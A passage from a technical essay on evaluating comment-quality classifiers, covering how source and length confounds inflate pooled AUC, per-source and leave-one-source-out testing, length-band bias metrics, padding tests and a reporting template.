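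The length model's drop from 0.93 to 0.82 also doesn't prove that length stops working on other sites. The CNN and BERT fell nearly as much in the same test, by nine points, and finished only one or two points ahead of the length model. So these results don't show that the networks had learned much beyond length.

Any model would probably lose some accuracy here because the labels mean different things. C3's labels are crowd judgments of single comments, while the other set's labels come from moderators' choices and judgments of threads. Even a perfect judge of comments would disagree with the Yahoo label on a good comment in a bad thread. C3 also contains only top-level comments, whereas most of the annotated Yahoo comments are replies.

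The aggressiveness features did better on the Times and Yahoo set than on C3, even though the model was trained on C3. Insults are probably rare among Picks and common in bad Yahoo threads, so they distinguish these two sources better than they distinguish good from poor comments within one newspaper.

The CNN did worst in the reverse direction, scoring below even the length model, although its errors on C3 had depended least on length. Kolhatkar and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data and to taking good and bad examples from different sources. A network that had learned each site's style would fail this way, but they did not test whether the CNN had done so.

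### What a pooled score can hide

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a more useful measure than F1 for this problem because it needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen constructive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one, with ties counting half. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Take two sites with 500 comments each. At site A, 90% of the comments are constructive, and at site B, 10% are. A model that knows only the site gives every comment from A a score of 0.9 and every comment from B a score of 0.1. If it calls everything from A constructive and everything from B poor, it is right about 900 of the 1,000 comments, or 90%. For the AUC, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one constructive and one poor comment:

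| Constructive comment from | Poor comment from | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 202,500 | Correct |
| A | A | 22,500 | Tied |
| B | B | 22,500 | Tied |
| B | A | 2,500 | Wrong |

pooled AUC = (202,500 + ½ × 45,000) ÷ 250,000 = 0.90

Within each site, the model gives every comment the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. The model therefore cannot rank the comments in a discussion on either site.

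This calculation needs only the counts of good and poor comments from each source, so a builder can do it for any number of sources before training anything. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) give the general formula in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*. For the Times and Yahoo set, the formula gives 1.0. A high result means that the source carries information about the label, but a particular model may not use that information, so Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the result from a model's AUC.

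*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled AUC as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUC between groups

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both comments come from the same group. In the example it is 45,000 ÷ 250,000, or 18%. If the model's AUC within each site rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUC would rise only from 0.90 to 0.95. In the Times and Yahoo set, λ is zero, so a pooled AUC does not measure how well a model tells good comments from poor ones on the same site.

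An experiment on chest X-rays shows that uneven sources can inflate a model's score. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) varied how common pneumonia was in training images from two hospital systems. On a joint test set, AUC was 0.739 when the rates were balanced and 0.899 when they were most uneven in one direction. The model trained on the most uneven data scored only 0.641 at a third hospital system.

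Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is, as simulations in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) show. Suppose one of two sites has more good comments and also shorter ones. A model that rewards length may rank comments reasonably well within each site but put the first site's good comments below the second site's poor ones.

### Evaluating each source

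Per-source evaluation compares good comments with poor ones, so it needs both kinds from every source, preferably labelled in the same way. If a source lacks either kind, the builder has to label more of its comments. At C3's rate of 8 cents a judgement, five judgements on each of 400 comments would cost $160 before fees. With 200 good and 200 poor comments, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.04. With 50 of each, the margin is about 0.09, which is too wide to compare similar models.

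Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, show how much such a breakdown can change the picture. They trained a network to tell mutant mice from ordinary ones using skull scans pooled from 23 studies. Its overall AUC was 0.927. On studies that supplied only one kind of mouse it was 0.992, but on the nine that had both kinds in the test set it was 0.729. The network wrongly called 68% of the ordinary mice in those nine studies mutants, compared with 4% of those from studies without mutants. (Even 0.729 is not a true within-study figure, because it pools the nine studies.)

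Each kind of test supports a different claim. An ordinary random split estimates performance on new comments from the same sites. Comparing comments only within a site tests whether the model can tell good comments from poor ones there. To claim that a model will work on a new site, the builder has to leave one source out of training, test on it, and repeat this for each source. The Times and Yahoo set can't be used for this last test either, because without the Times the training data has no constructive comments.

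In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a classifier of malicious prompts on 18 text datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. Eleven of the datasets contained only one class. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes. Having both labels in every source therefore makes it possible to measure a model's reliance on the source, but doesn't prevent it.

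Testing on newer comments doesn't replace testing by source. Verma's classifiers did almost as well on later articles from the same fake-news corpus because the publishers' styles had hardly changed. A validation set from the training sources doesn't reveal how well a classifier will do on unfamiliar data either. In the test on new topics, DistilBERT had a validation F1 above 0.999 but a test F1 of 0.26.

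*Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) recommends measuring performance within each centre before combining the results. A builder who needs one summary figure for a comment classifier can do this by averaging the AUCs from the separate sites. The builder should also report the lowest AUC, because good results on other sites don't help readers of that one.

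But a model that relies on length can pass all these tests. Longer comments tend to be better on many sites, so a model that counts words can do well on each site and on a new one, as the length model did on Kolhatkar and Taboada's Globe and Mail comments. The builder has to divide the comments by length to find this reliance on length.

### Comparing comments across length bands

The builder has to compare long comments with shorter ones to detect a bonus that every long comment gets. Scoring long comments separately, as Yahoo! JAPAN did, can't reveal it.

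Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, devised measures for a similar problem in toxicity models, which gave harmless comments high scores for mentioning certain identities. With "constructive" in place of "toxic" and a length band in place of an identity group, the three AUC measures become:

- **Subgroup AUC:** constructive against poor comments, both from the band.
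- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative): constructive comments from other bands against poor ones from this band. A low value for the longest band means that long, poor comments outrank shorter, good ones.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive): poor comments from other bands against constructive ones from this band. A low value for the shortest band means that short, good comments rank below longer, poor ones.

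The invented set of 1,000 comments from earlier has 400 long constructive, 100 long poor, 100 short constructive and 400 short poor comments. Suppose a model ranks every pair correctly, except that it usually puts long, poor comments above short, constructive ones.

| Constructive comment | Poor comment | Share of all pairs | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Short | 64% | 100% |
| Long | Long | 16% | 100% |
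| Short | Short | 16% | 100% |
| Short | Long | 4% | 25% |
| All | All | 100% | 97% |

The pooled AUC is 0.97 and the AUC within each length band is 1.0, yet the classifier scores a long, poor comment above a short, good one three times out of four. Such pairs matter most in a padding attack, but they make up only 4% of all pairs, so these errors have little effect on the pooled AUC.

Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in an early version of Perspective's toxicity model. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model could tell the toxic ones among them from the harmless ones. But the BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so harmless sentences with the word scored as more toxic than toxic sentences without it more often than not. In a later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

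Their other measure, the average equality gap, compares comments that have the same label. For poor comments in a length band, it is:

gap = ½ − chance that a poor comment from another band scores higher than a poor comment from this band

The gap is zero if neither group tends to score higher and +0.5 if the band's poor comments always score higher. The gap can reveal a length bonus before it is large enough to put comments in the wrong order. But a small positive gap for long comments isn't necessarily a fault, because a long, poor comment may be slightly better than a short, poor one.

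With three or more length bands, a table shows the AUCs most clearly, with a row for each band of constructive comments and a column for each band of poor ones. The bands should suit the site, and dividing its comments into three equal groups by length is a reasonable start. Long, poor comments may be too scarce to test without extra labelling. The label audit should come first, since these measures assume the labels are correct.

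Results by length can also show where a correction worked. Borkan and colleagues reported comments under 100 characters separately because Perspective's developers had aimed their correction mainly at short comments. The correction improved most results for that group but changed the results for all comments much less.

### A reporting template

This template adapts Schuler and Schuler's checks to comments and adds the tests for length and padding.

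| What to report | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive and poor comments in each source and length band, and how people labelled them | Whether source or length predicts the label | Whether the model uses either |
| AUC of a model that knows only the source, and of one that knows only the length | How well a shortcut could do on this test set | How much of the model's score comes from the shortcut |
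| Model's AUC within each source, with margins of error | Whether it separates good from poor comments on the same site | Whether it does so by length |
| AUC for each source when left out of training | Whether the model works on a new site | Why it fails, if labels or cut-offs differ |
| AUC for every pair of length bands, within each source | Whether long, poor comments outrank short, good ones | Whether length itself is the cause |
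| False positive rate at the live threshold, by source and length band | Which poor comments the site would promote | What happens at another threshold |
| Flip rate in the paired padding test, by source and kind of padding | Whether added filler changes the label | How the model handles kinds of padding not in the test |

All rows except the last test the model on comments as people wrote them, without simulating an attacker. A model that does well on all of those rows may still score deliberately padded comments too highly.

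Finding a shortcut does not remove it. Fomin tried adversarial training, reweighting and other standard remedies, and none closed the gap between scores from ordinary cross-validation and scores from leaving whole datasets out. Polak and colleagues reweighted their training data so that each source had the same share of positive cases. This roughly halved the gap for one set of audio features, from 0.113 to 0.052, but reduced it only from 0.206 to 0.194 for another. A builder who changes a model after seeing its test results has to run all the tests again, preferably on comments that weren't used to choose the change.
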